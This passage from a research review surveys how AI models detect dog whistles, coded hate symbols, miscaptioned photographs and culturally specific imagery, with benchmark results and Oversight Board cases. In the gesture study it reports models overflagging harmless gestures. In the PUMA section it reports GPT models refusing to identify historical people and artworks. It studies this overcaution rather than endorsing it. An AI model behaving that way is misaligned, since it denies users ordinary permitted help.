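The models beat the crowdworkers, who were mostly outsiders, the people dog whistles are meant to fool. But the first task is easier than it looks, because only 25 of the 100 sentences used a glossary word innocently. A program that flagged every glossary word would have scored 75%.

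Kruk and colleagues then gave GPT-4 an easier task. They told it a word's coded meaning, asked which of about ten sentences used the word that way, and kept only the answers it repeated across three runs. They applied this method to 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congress and got a dataset of 16,550 coded uses.

When the researchers checked 400 of these by hand, 85.3% were correct. In some of the others, people had used the word against a new target. The glossary lists "terrorist" as a dog whistle against Muslims, for example, but some Reddit users used it against liberals. Counting such cases as correct raises the figure to 89.4%. In most of the remaining errors, the speaker referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it, such as a member of Congress who warned that the campaign against terrorism could become a war against Islam. Models made a similar mistake with counterspeech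 in FBHM, which also includes memes with disguised wording.

The dataset can't show how many coded uses GPT-4 missed, because the researchers accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms.

### Finding codes that nobody has listed

*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software can discover new dog whistles. Each system received a fifth of the known dog whistles in a large collection of posts and had to find the rest. The score combined precision and recall, with more weight on precision. No earlier method scored above 6 out of 100.

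The researchers' own system, EarShot, looks for posts similar to ones containing known dog whistles, then extracts likely terms from them with either a language model or a filter and a keyword program. Its best score was 23.3 on Reddit posts from *Silent Signals*, all of which GPT-4 had judged to contain a dog whistle. On more realistic collections, it reached only 5.7 for Gab, a far-right social network, and 4.6 for Twitter.

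One version of EarShot found 60% of the hidden terms on Twitter, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were correct, so a moderator would have had to check over 100 suggestions to find each correct one. The true share of correct suggestions may be somewhat higher, because real dog whistles missing from the glossary counted as mistakes. No system found any of the emoji dog whistles, such as the "OK" hand sign, and recent terms were also difficult.

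### Later language models

These studies used models that are now well out of date. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether newer open models could identify which words belonged to the private vocabularies of two extremist forums, Stormfront (white supremacist) and Incels (misogynist). The best model, Llama 3.3, had an F1 score of 64.4 for Stormfront and 80.0 for Incels.

De Kock and colleagues conclude that the Incels vocabulary is easier, partly because members keep reusing the same word parts. But in-group words made up 46% of the Incels test and only 13% of the Stormfront test, so answering "yes" every time would have given an F1 of 63 for Incels and 23 for Stormfront. The model's advantage over that strategy was larger on Stormfront, where it scored lower.

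Llama 3.3 also had to define the words. Without context, 44.7% of its definitions of the Incels words were correct. This rose to 90.3% when it was given ten posts that used the word and fuller instructions that named the forum and its ideology. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from missing context rather than an inability to use it.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that guidance helps. The three language models it tested were best at detecting coded language in 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts when the prompt described the common ways of encoding a meaning. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded but non-hateful complaints in Chinese online reviews. Gemini-2.5-Flash found the most complaints but raised more false alarms, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance of precision and recall.

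### Tests with pictures

*SoUnD Framework* (2023), a guide to auditing datasets, listed the share of images with hateful symbols as a measurement "not yet possible by automated methods". Newer models recognise at least some of the best-known symbols. For *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025), researchers asked a language model for the 20 most notorious hate symbols and found 45 images of them online. GPT-4o classified 39 of the images as hateful. But a list of notorious symbols is unlikely to include obscure codes, and the test included no harmless symbols, so it can't measure false alarms.

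For *Mind the Gesture* (2025), Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues collected photographs of 25 gestures and asked people from the relevant regions how offensive each would be in a given country. They left out the Nazi salute because AI systems always rejected it in early trials. GPT-4o flagged 87% of the offensive cases as offensive, but also 58% of the harmless ones.

The researchers then described a scene for each gesture, choosing suitable settings for the harmless ones, which should have made those easier to judge. Instead, GPT-4o and two other models that already flagged too much flagged harmless gestures even more often, at rates between 67% and 85%. The added context did not help these models because they treat any question about a gesture as a warning.

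But most of these gestures are openly rude or friendly, and their meanings vary by country rather than by in-group. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examines how VLMs justify their answers about hateful memes, comes closer to dog whistles. The errors it lists include missing coded hate and overreacting to keywords, but the study is qualitative and doesn't establish how common these errors are.

No published test appears to have shown VLMs the same symbol in both innocent and hostile posts from the same country, or measured how well they detect number codes in pictures. The claim that VLMs miss visual dog whistles therefore rests largely on research with text. Applying that research to images is partly reasonable, because a VLM relies on a language model for much of its background knowledge. If the language model has never encountered a code, the VLM is unlikely to understand it in a picture.

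Other results on text may not carry over to images. Sasse and colleagues attribute the failures on emojis to how language models split text into tokens, but a VLM given a screenshot processes the emoji as part of the picture. It could also fail in a new way, by not recognising the shape of a rune whose meaning it can explain in text.

### Monkey emojis aimed at Black people

Real cases show how much context can matter. In February 2026, the Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind Facebook's owner, Meta, decided a case about two posts from May 2025. The Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech* describes both.

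A Facebook user in Brazil posted a clip from the film *The Hangover* in which two characters argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video named the characters "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and mentioned boys rising in Brazilian football, and the caption was a monkey emoji. The other post was a comment on an Instagram video from Ireland condemning a racist incident. The commenter hoped the situation would "blow up" and looked forward to fun in the street with "all the" monkeys, using emojis for the last word.

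On its own, the clip is a joke about a monkey. To see the insult, a viewer has to connect the emoji with the footballers and know that racists compare Black people to monkeys. Meta's classifiers identified both posts but took no action. Human reviewers also left them up after 74 people reported them and some appealed. Meta removed the posts in July 2025, after the Board selected the cases.

The Board overturned the original decisions because Meta's rules ban dehumanising comparisons between animals and people of a particular race. It also found removal necessary and proportionate, given the hostility towards Black footballers and rising racism in Ireland. It recommended that Meta audit the training data for its hate classifiers and keep it up to date with examples of emoji use in all languages, including new hateful uses.

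Meta accepted this recommendation in full in April 2026, according to *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), a page the company updates as the case proceeds. Meta also said that its training data already included hateful emojis and that it generally updated the data daily. If so, a shortage of examples may not have caused the failure. Meta plans to share what it learns with the Board confidentially, so the findings may not become public.

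The case is weak evidence about VLMs because Meta told the Board that large language models, which it now uses more widely in moderation, had not reviewed either post.

### The man and the devil

Platforms also miss hate that is barely coded. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* concerns a Facebook post from November 2025. The image shows a bearded man in a kippah and a jacket with a Star of David, laughing with a red, horned devil. It relies on an old association between Jews and evil, which the caption states outright by claiming that Jews enable every "evil force" and blackmail politicians and the media.

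A user reported the post, but Meta left it up until the Board raised the case. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026) says the company then removed it as a harmful stereotype, and dates the Board's decision to 11 June. Neither account says whether a person or a machine made the original mistake. Reading the caption should have been enough to catch the post, so the case provides little evidence about whether models understand coded images.

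The Board noted that Meta now relies more on user reports to find hateful content. This may work for a caption like that one, but it is a poor way to find dog whistles, because outsiders don't notice them and insiders have little reason to report them.

### When the symbol is innocent

A platform could catch more coded hate by removing every post with a suspicious symbol, but it would also remove posts from people who use the symbol for other reasons. For example, Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) acknowledges that neo-Nazis use the kolovrat, a type of swastika, but that some pagans also use it with no apparent extremist intent.

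The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) describes how Meta sorts hate symbols into three groups. The first is a short list of notorious symbols, and the second is a much longer list of symbols that mostly appear in hateful contexts, such as the kolovrat. Meta normally removes symbols in both groups unless the context makes the use acceptable, as in a political discussion. The third group contains a few symbols with common innocent uses, such as the Odal rune, and specialists look for other signs of hate before one of these is removed.

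The Board considered two posts with the Odal rune. One combined it with a swastika necklace, a rifle and the slogan "Defend Europe". The Board found that together these glorified white supremacy, even if each alone might not break the rules. The other post advertised drawings of the rune around a sword, with a neutral account of its history, and the Board agreed that it should stay up. A model that only recognised the rune would have treated both posts alike.

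Written policies for AI systems can make this mistake more likely. *SafeVision* (2025) describes an image safety classifier with a policy against images that promote hate, whose examples include the Celtic cross and the skull and crossbones. A careful reader would not apply the policy to a gravestone or a pirate flag, but a model that matched pictures to the list might.

The Board worried that Meta was removing too many harmless posts. It asked the company to audit its lists regularly and to detect sudden rises in wrongful removals. Meta had not completed a systematic audit of either of its two short lists.

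Even with the full context, experts can disagree. The Board also considered a picture of a woman wearing a scarf with a kolovrat and the words "Slavic Army", with a caption about Slavic pride. Most of the members who decided the case thought it glorified white nationalism, but a minority rejected any automatic link between the two.

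## Can models detect a genuine photo with a false caption?

Unlike a dog whistle, an out-of-context image has no hidden meaning, so a viewer can understand it perfectly and still be fooled by its false caption. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) cites a count across 49 fact-checking organisations in which out-of-context images were the largest category of visual misinformation in 2026, ahead of edited and AI-generated images.

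### A flood in Padang

After floods and landslides in Indonesia, news outlets and social media users shared a photograph of a flooded neighbourhood as a scene from the disaster. The photograph was genuine and did show an Indonesian flood, so nothing in the image looked suspicious. The fact-checking site Dismislab showed that the photograph was from a different flood.

Checking the claim meant establishing whether the picture showed Sumatra, Aceh or Papua, and whether it showed the recent disaster. Dismislab ran a reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture online, and found a Reuters report from 11 March 2024 about floods in West Sumatra that had killed 26 people. The picture showed a residential area of Padang, according to the Reuters caption, and the photo service of Indonesia's state news agency had taken it by drone on 8 March.

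Comparing the two captions shows that one is false, because a photograph published in March 2024 can't show a later flood. Checking the location alone would not always have been enough, because Padang is on Sumatra and a caption that mentioned only Sumatra would have named the correct island even though it described the wrong disaster.

An earlier copy of a photograph can disprove its caption even when nobody knows where the photograph was taken. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried a fact-check of a picture that supposedly showed victims of the 2025 floods in Punjab. The checkers could not establish the location, but a media outlet had shared the picture in 2020, which ruled out 2025. Failing to find an earlier copy does not prove that a photograph is new, because the search engine may have missed one.

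Copies can also differ from the original. *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, from the Australian news agency AAP, describes a clip of a 2021 mudslide in Japan that someone had mirrored and passed off as footage from Nepal. The clip had over 360,000 views. A reverse image search still found the source.

Sometimes a picture contains a clue. VERA Files' *Fact check photo shows flooding in Brazil not in Bulacan* traced a photograph said to show a Philippine province to a video from southern Brazil. The video shows the Arena do Grêmio, a football stadium, so a person or model that recognised it could have identified the place without a search.

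Software that looks for signs of editing or AI generation is little help, because a genuine photo with a false caption has no such signs. Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026), in *Fact or Fake?*, tested such detectors on two collections of misleading posts, some of which contained edited or AI-generated pictures. The detectors had F1 scores between 26 and 53. A system that searched for evidence and then had AI agents argue for and against the claim scored about 81 on one collection and 55 on the other. Giving this system the detectors' results lowered its scores by 4 to 8 points, apparently because evidence that a photo is unedited can mislead a system into accepting a false caption.

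### How researchers made false pairs

Training a detector takes thousands of examples, more than fact-checkers can easily supply, so researchers have produced them automatically. Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, started with photographs and captions from the *Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*. For each caption, a program looked for a plausible but wrong photograph from another story. It used one of four methods:

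- the photograph that CLIP rated as most similar to the caption
- the photograph whose own caption was most similar
- a photograph of the same person at a different event
- a photograph of the same type of place

For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami, the last method chose a photograph of a highway in Chile that an earthquake had destroyed. The program used only stories at least 30 days apart, to avoid accidentally choosing a photograph that fitted the caption.

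Every caption appears once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, so a model that receives only the captions can do no better than guess. Random mismatches would have been too easy, because CLIP chose the right photograph for a caption 97% of the time when the other four options were random. Luo and colleagues therefore filtered the pairs until CLIP scored the right photograph higher than the wrong one only half the time.

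The remaining false pairs were convincing. Crowdworkers who judged 200 pairs without a search engine accepted 96% of the genuine ones but rejected only 35% of the false ones.

COSMOS, a collection from the same year, instead pairs each image with two captions from different sources, and the model has to decide whether they conflict. For the Padang photograph, it would receive both the Reuters caption and the later one. This makes the task much easier than a fact-checker's, because someone has already found the earlier caption.

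Other researchers have tested models on single image-caption pairs from the COSMOS test set. Half of its 1,700 items are true pairs from news outlets, and half are misleading pairs from the fact-checking site Snopes. In *VERITE*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) found that a model given only the captions reached 72.6% accuracy, while versions also given the images reached at most 66.9%. In a sample of 200 pairs, they classified 41% as false claims with a loosely related picture, such as a claim about dead people voting. A model can reject such a claim without the picture, so success on COSMOS is weak evidence that it can detect a misused photograph.

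### High scores without checking facts

Models can't do well on NewsCLIPpings using only the text, but they can take another shortcut. *Similarity over Factuality* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) presents MUSE, a simple program that does well on the benchmark without checking any facts.

MUSE starts with a photograph and its caption. It takes the results of two web searches, one that used the caption to find photographs and one that used the photograph to find text, and keeps the closest match from each. This gives two photographs and two texts, which form six pairs. MUSE uses CLIP to compute the cosine similarity of each pair and gives only these six numbers, not the photographs or texts, to a small classifier.

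The similarity between the photograph and its caption was enough for 80.7% accuracy. The median similarity was 0.27 for genuine pairs and 0.19 for false ones. This difference makes sense because a newspaper published each genuine photograph with its caption, while the program that made the false pairs had to use photographs from other stories. The filter in NewsCLIPpings should have removed much of the difference, but it used a smaller version of CLIP than MUSE does, which may be why the difference still showed up with the larger version.

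With all six numbers, accuracy rose to 90.0%. The searches help because a search for a BBC caption often finds the BBC's own article, with the same photograph. The median similarity between the original photograph and the found one was 0.91 for genuine pairs and 0.69 for false ones. The classifier can therefore learn to accept a pair if the web contains a close match. This rule is dangerous outside the test, because the web also contains many copies of popular falsehoods.

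### The drop on real cases

VERITE tests models on real cases drawn from 338 Snopes and Reuters articles about genuine pictures with false captions. One picture shows a railway bridge that collapsed into water. The false caption places the collapse in 2022, during the war between Russia and Ukraine, while the true one dates it to June 2020 in the Russian region of Murmansk. VERITE also pairs most of the true captions with a similar but wrong picture, in this case one of a collapsed railway bridge in Chile.

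This gives three types of pair: 338 true, 338 "miscaptioned" (the right picture with a false caption) and 324 "out-of-context" (a true caption with the wrong picture). Each picture appears with both a true and a false caption, and most true captions appear with both a right and a wrong picture. The builders also removed giveaway words such as "allegedly" and rewrote the false captions in the style of the true ones.

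The table shows the accuracy of MUSE and of AITR, a larger neural network that uses the same similarities. Both learned from NewsCLIPpings.

| | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE, true or out-of-context | VERITE, true or miscaptioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 90.0% | 80.5% | 51.2% |
| AITR | 93.3% | 81.0% | 51.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | about 50% | 50% |

Both systems were barely better than guessing on miscaptioned pictures. MUSE accepted 90% of the true pairs but also 88% of the miscaptioned ones. Changing a year or a city hardly affects how well a caption fits a picture. For example, NewsMeter's *Fact Check* describes a 2017 photograph from Bihar of a man wading through floodwater beside a raft of banana trees loaded with grain. A Facebook caption described the man, raft and grain correctly but placed the scene in Punjab.

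In VERITE, text found on the web was more similar to the false captions than to the true ones (median similarity of 0.46 versus 0.32), possibly because a search for a famous fake finds pages that repeat the false claim, including articles that debunk it. A system has to work out whether a page supports or rejects a claim, which similarity can't show.

Some of the failure comes from the training data, since NewsCLIPpings contains no false captions. The VERITE study also paired news photographs with misleading captions written by Reddit users. Adding such pairs to the training data raised accuracy on VERITE by 9.2%.

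### Systems that search for evidence

A vision-language model could in principle compare the details of two captions, as a fact-checker does. SNIFFER (Peng Qi and colleagues, 2024) adapts the open model InstructBLIP for this purpose. The developers trained it first to write news captions and then to detect mismatches, with instructions written by GPT-4 that focused on the names of people, places and organisations.

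SNIFFER's internal check looks for contradictions between the picture and the caption, and its external check compares the caption with text from web pages that contain the picture. SNIFFER then combines the results into a verdict with an explanation. The Padang photograph would pass the internal check, because the picture shows a flood and the caption describes one. The external check could catch the error, but only if the search found the Reuters caption and the model detected the conflicting dates.

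SNIFFER scored 88.4% on NewsCLIPpings, compared with 47.4% for InstructBLIP without the extra training. On VERITE it scored 74.0%. DEFAME and MAD-Sherlock, newer systems that both use GPT-4o, did a little better on VERITE, at 78.4% and 79.5%, but were still slightly below the 80.5% that MUSE gets from similarity alone. These scores are for true and out-of-context pairs, so they don't measure whether the newer systems can detect a false date or place, which MUSE fails to do.

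Without a search, models do poorly on real cases. Kheddache and Lalonde (2025), in *Effectiveness of Large Multimodal Models in Detecting Disinformation*, tested GPT-4o on 1,000 items from AMMeBa, a collection of real-world misinformation. Half of the items were false, and GPT-4o classified 57% of all items correctly. A newer model may recognize more photographs and events than GPT-4o, which is now old, but no model can identify the origin of a photograph from memory if the photograph was not in its training data.

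### Posts from X

Fact-checkers usually restate a claim clearly before they judge it, whereas social media posts are often vague, sarcastic or incomplete. *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces X-POSE, a collection of 5,704 posts with images from X, about half of them misleading. The labels come from Community Notes, where users add corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. The collection excludes edited and AI-generated images.

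To gather evidence, the open VLM Gemma 3 rewrites each post as a clear claim, lists the people, places and dates involved, and writes search queries. The system searches the web with the queries and the image, then removes pages from social media and from outlets with a poor record. Another VLM picks out the passages that bear on the claim. One post claimed that a photograph showed a Muslim congresswoman training at an Al Qaeda camp. The search found that the photograph dated from 1978 and that she was born in 1982.

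The researchers also built a small detector, TRENT, which compares the text with the evidence, the image with the evidence, and the text with the image. For each comparison, it takes a vector *a* from the post and a vector *b* that summarises what it is being compared with, and joins four lists of numbers:

[a ; b ; |a − b| ; a × b]

The difference |a − b| is large where the two vectors differ, and the element-wise product a × b is large where both have strong values. Replacing this step with a simpler one lowered TRENT's macro-F1 from 63.1 to 60.4.

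The table compares TRENT with commercial and open VLMs given the same passages. The middle column shows results using only evidence published before the post. The last column covers the 120 test posts whose notes at least 90% of raters found helpful, so their labels are more reliable.

| Macro-F1 | All evidence | Earlier evidence only | High-agreement posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRENT | 63.1 | 62.2 | 70.8 |
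| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.3 | 59.9 | 64.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 60.9 | 60.3 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 57.5 | 54.7 | 57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 65.4 |
| MUSE | 53.4 | 53.8 | 57.3 |

Guessing would score about 50, so none of these systems is close to replacing a fact-checker. MUSE's sharp drop in score suggests that X-POSE removed the shortcut that worked on NewsCLIPpings.

TRENT's 1.8-point lead over Gemini 3 Flash is small, amounting to about ten of the 557 posts in the full test. TRENT also had an advantage because it trained on over 4,500 X-POSE posts, while the VLMs had no such training. The VLMs couldn't run their own searches, so the test doesn't show how well a current model would do if it could follow up a doubtful result with another query. Several were also small, cheap versions.

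Some of the labels are wrong, which limits how high any system can score. One post joked that a president speaking behind a bulletproof barrier looked as if he had been frozen in an ice cube. It is labeled misinformation because a user attached a note about the photograph's date, although only 7 of 192 raters found the note helpful. TRENT classified the post as correct, and most people would probably agree.

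### Missing, misleading and late evidence

Retrieving evidence seems to help less on real posts than on artificial pairs of images and captions. On the artificial pairs in NewsCLIPpings, evidence raised RED-DOT's accuracy from 81.7% to 90.3%, but much of this gain probably came from finding the original article. On the real posts in X-POSE, TRENT scored 59.2 without evidence and 63.1 with it. The gain was similarly modest when models searched for the background to memes.

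TRENT also scored 59.2 without any evidence to check the claim against, which is better than guessing. It may have learned which topics, phrases or kinds of picture are common in misleading posts. These patterns may help on average, but they can't show whether a particular photograph is from Padang.

The searches for evidence found no relevant passage for 919 of the 5,704 posts (16%), and the study gives no separate score for these posts. A cautious system would answer "not enough evidence" for them, but the test allows only "true" or "misinformation".

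It is unclear whether image searches or text searches matter more. According to the study, losing the results of image searches does more harm. This is true for the high-agreement posts, where TRENT's score fell from 70.8 to 64.0 without image searches and to 68.3 without text searches. On the full test, however, TRENT scored 61.8 without image searches and only 59.5 without text searches. The high-agreement result fits the way fact-checkers work, but it comes from only 120 posts.

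Misleading evidence can be worse than none. One post used a photograph from the University of Ottawa to mock Columbia University students for misspelling "Palestine". The search found an article on a highly partisan website that repeated the claim, and TRENT accepted the claim. Allowing pages from social media and unreliable outlets lowered TRENT's overall score by about 2 points. Filtering them out only partly solves the problem, because many of the remaining pages came from unrated sites.

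Another problem is that about half of the articles appeared after the post they were supposed to check, so a fact-checker working on the day of the post would not have had them. Some probably existed only because the post had spread. Without these later articles, TRENT's score fell by only 0.9 points, keeping about three quarters of the gain from retrieval. In a harder test, TRENT was trained on posts up to November 2024 and scored 60.1 on posts from January to April 2025, again using only earlier evidence. The VLMs might have an unfair advantage in such tests, because their training data could include later articles about the events.

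The losses from late evidence may be small partly because the systems use little evidence of any kind. A system that relied heavily on finding an authoritative debunking article would lose more.

### Full stops in Nepali captions

Most of this research uses English. *NEPOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) presents 545 images from Nepal, each with one true and one false caption. Of the 1,090 captions, 78.5% are in Nepali, 14.5% are in English, and the rest mix the two. Most come from fact-checking organisations. In one example, a provincial official used photographs of Delhi as evidence of local building work. To catch such a claim, a model needs to know, or be able to find out, what places in Nepal and India look like.

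The collection turned out not to test whether models can detect a genuine photo with a false caption. mBERT, a text-only model, had a macro-F1 of 94.7, and the best system using both text and images scored 94.6. When Khatiwada replaced the test images with black squares or with images from other pairs, the combined system changed at most one of its 228 answers.

The reason is how the collection was made. Each image appears with both a true and a false caption, so a model can't get the answer from the image alone. But each caption appears with only one image, whereas VERITE's true captions appear with more than one, so a model can get the answer from any difference in style between true and false captions. Fact-checkers wrote most true captions as full sentences, while the false ones were often fragments. About 98% of the true captions ended in a full stop or its Nepali equivalent, the danda,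 compared with 11% of the false ones. The true caption was also longer in four out of five pairs.

A simple classifier that used only punctuation and similar features scored 92.5. When Khatiwada removed the punctuation and retrained the neural models, their scores fell by about 21 points, to 73.9 for the text-only model and 72.6 for the combined one. Punctuation had therefore helped the models, as hashtags did in the sarcasm data. Without punctuation, the models still did better than chance, possibly because of other differences in wording. Some captions included phrases from the original articles, such as "claim is false", which were more common in the true captions than in the false ones.

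The finding that text is enough therefore applies to this collection, not to false captions in Nepal generally. The study also tested only older or smaller models, so it provides little evidence about current VLMs. Khatiwada recommends attaching false captions to different images, matching the style of true and false captions, and always reporting how well a text-only model does.

### Do people learn from a chatbot?

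Even an imperfect system could be useful if it taught people to check photographs themselves. Jaidka and colleagues tested this in the United States, India and Singapore, with about 2,200 people in the main analysis. Participants judged six genuine photographs paired with false claims. One showed a 2020 parade of Amish Trump supporters in Ohio, with a caption about more than 200,000 Amish people registering to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024.

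The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive links to sources, a written explanation, a conversation with a chatbot or, as a control, unrelated news. The chatbot followed SNIFFER's procedure but ran on Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model. Before giving its verdict, it asked participants to compare the picture with the caption and the caption with the evidence, consider the source, and weigh the surrounding evidence.

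The chatbot made people's judgments slightly more accurate than the control group's, by about 0.07 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 0.1 standard deviations. Links and written explanations had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. The chatbot's benefit is very small, considering that people in all three groups also received the original caption of each false item and a link to its source.

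All three kinds of help reduced people's willingness to share false claims by 0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations, and the chatbot did no better than plain links. Before answering, these groups also learned that they had seen "many true and false news" items, so some of their caution may have come from this warning rather than from the corrections.

A week later, 2,142 participants judged claims without help, and the chatbot's advantage had disappeared. Relative to the control group, the chatbot group's accuracy had fallen by 0.10 points, while the other two groups' had barely changed. So there was no sign that people had learned the chatbot's method. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that a friendly, thorough conversation leads people to trust the verdict without practising the steps used to reach it.

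There is weaker evidence that the chatbot left people worse at judging photographs. The pooled decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the results differed by country. In India, accuracy also fell on claims the chatbot had never discussed, but the size of the fall depended on which earlier answers the researchers used as the baseline. In Singapore, accuracy fell only on claims people had already seen. In the United States, there was no consistent effect. One short session is also a weak test of teaching, and people might remember more if they practised the same steps on many photographs.

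## Do models read images equally well across cultures?

A model may read one culture's images worse than another's because it doesn't know the first culture's references or reads its language poorly. An image may also have no single right reading, because people in different cultures can disagree about what it means or whether it is offensive. These problems need different remedies, but a low score alone isn't enough to tell which of them caused it.

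*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guest at a celebration in Japan who presents a ceramic plate decorated with four koi. The Japanese word for four sounds like the word for death, so the gift is offensive, but three fish would be harmless. A model that has never come across this association lacks the knowledge needed to recognize the offense, and even one that knows it could misread a greeting written on the wrapping. If Japanese people disagreed about whether the plate was offensive or charming, no amount of training would give the model an answer that satisfied everyone.

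### Everyday behaviour in 16 countries

*NormViz* contains 3,272 pairs of images that differ in one culturally relevant detail, such as the number of fish. Given the country where the scene is set, the model labels each image culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral. A pair counts as correct only if both labels are right, so random guessing would succeed on about 11% of pairs.

The researchers also gave the models a written description of each scene, either with the image or instead of it, to distinguish the models' visual perception from their background knowledge.

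| Pairs labelled correctly | Image | Image and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 37.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0% | 30.8% | 32.7% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.5% | 27.5% | 32.4% |

GPT-5.2 did twice as well when given a description instead of the image, so part of the problem is noticing the relevant detail. This comparison may overstate that part, because the descriptions were the prompts used to generate or find the images, and they single out the detail that matters, such as chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice. Even with the descriptions, GPT-5.2 failed on more than half of the pairs. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that cultural reasoning is the biggest barrier.

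The labels may also lower the models' scores. In 64% of the pairs, the model has to tell a meaningful image from a neutral one, and the difference is vague. For example, changing a red envelope to a yellow one is supposed to make a gift neutral. Three people from the country judged each pair, but only two had to agree. The study doesn't report how people score on the test, so it is unclear how far 45% is from what an informed person would get.

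Models did worst on countries in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and South-East Asia, and better on Western Europe, Argentina and Brazil. Training on 64,000 AI-generated images with explanations raised the score of the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL from 14.9% to 27.7%. The gains were largest in the regions where models had been weakest, although the score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points. Only 7% of the test images are real photographs, and these were the hardest for the models, so the scores may overstate the models' ability.

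*ValueGround* (2026) found a smaller gap between countries when it tested whether models can match pictures to a country's values. Average accuracy ranged from 58.1% for Mexico to 68.8% for the United States.

### Festivals and wildfires

Fire can mean a celebration, a religious rite or a disaster. In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed nine models 67 images of festivals with fire and 10 of emergencies such as wildfires. They asked each model to identify "the cultural event or tradition" and give its name and general category. The table shows how often three of the models were right.

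| | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning Man (United States) | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Las Fallas (Spain) | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Inti Raymi (Peru) | 43% | 14% | 14% |
| Samhuinn (Scotland) | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| Sadeh (Iran) | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Huobajie (China) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergencies | 100% | 90% | 70% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the pattern to a Western bias in the training data. The festivals' fame fits the results better, because the models recognised Peru's Inti Raymi more often than Scotland's Samhuinn. A lesser-known festival in a Western country can be as hard for a model to recognise as one in Iran.

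The study also argues that models can name a festival without understanding it. For instance, Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognised Burning Man but categorised it only as music, while GPT-4o also mentioned art. This is weak evidence, because the models were never asked what a festival means or why people light the fires. In one of the study's examples, GPT-4o also correctly names Huobajie, the torch festival of China's Yi people, which conflicts with its score of 0%.

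Mistaking an emergency for a celebration is more serious. Qwen2.5-VL-72B labelled one wildfire as Guy Fawkes Night, the British bonfire festival. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt made such mistakes more likely by assuming a cultural event, but real users also ask leading questions. The test had only ten emergency images, so each mistake lowers a model's score by 10 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku made no mistakes on these images.

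### Newer models know more

Missing references are probably the easiest of the three problems to reduce. In *PUMA* (Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote 300 questions about images from Polish history and culture, contemporary life and geography. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39% to 48% in the three categories, while GPT-5.5 scored 73% to 77% and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 82% to 85%.

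Claude Fable 5 scored 85% on geography but only 62% on contemporary life, which includes television, sport and internet culture. Open models scored lower, with Gemma-4-31B between 32% and 47%.

A low score can reflect refusals to answer as well as missing knowledge. GPT models refused to identify people and works of art, even historical ones, more often than other models did, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. *PUMA* also has no matching questions about other countries, so it shows that models have learned a lot about Poland but not whether they have learned as much about it as about the United States.

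### A note to explain the joke

*MemeCULT-1K* tests how giving models cultural background affects their explanations of memes. Its 1,000 South Asian memes are in Bengali, English and Hindi, and each comes with a short cultural note and three explanations written by people. Thirteen models explained the memes with and without the notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated nine of the models from 1 to 5 on fluency, cultural correctness and how well they captured the humour.

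| Average rating of nine models | Meme only | Meme and note |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.78 | 3.60 |
| Hindi | 2.78 | 3.41 |
| Bengali | 2.14 | 3.28 |
| All | 2.57 | 3.43 |

Human raters who scored 300 of the memes saw a similar improvement, from an average of 2.75 to 3.54. The gain was small for models that were already strong. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose by 0.37 points, compared with 1.16 for the open model InternVL3.5-8B.

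Many of the notes contain part of the answer, so it doesn't follow that models mainly lack cultural knowledge. For example, the note for a meme about two Bangladeshi cricketers mentions that they make "similar cricketing mistakes". The correct explanation is that both break the stumps before catching the ball, so the note reveals the comparison the joke depends on. A note with only background would identify the players and explain the rule about stumps, leaving the model to find the similarity.

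The meme statistics also support this. Annotators judged that only 34% of the memes require prior cultural knowledge. More than half are difficult mainly because of the situation they show, such as an inner sleeve bunching up when someone puts on a second sweater. People in any cold country know this problem, yet one model read the picture as a joke about sweat until it had the note.

Some small models may have just repeated the notes. With notes, InternVL3.5-2B scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, 66.1 to 58.2, on an automatic measure of how close their explanations of the English memes were in meaning to the human explanations. But the judge rated InternVL3.5-2B's explanations much lower, at 3.04 to Gemini's 4.21. The same group of annotators wrote the notes and the human explanations, so copying a note would raise the similarity score even if the model didn't understand the joke.

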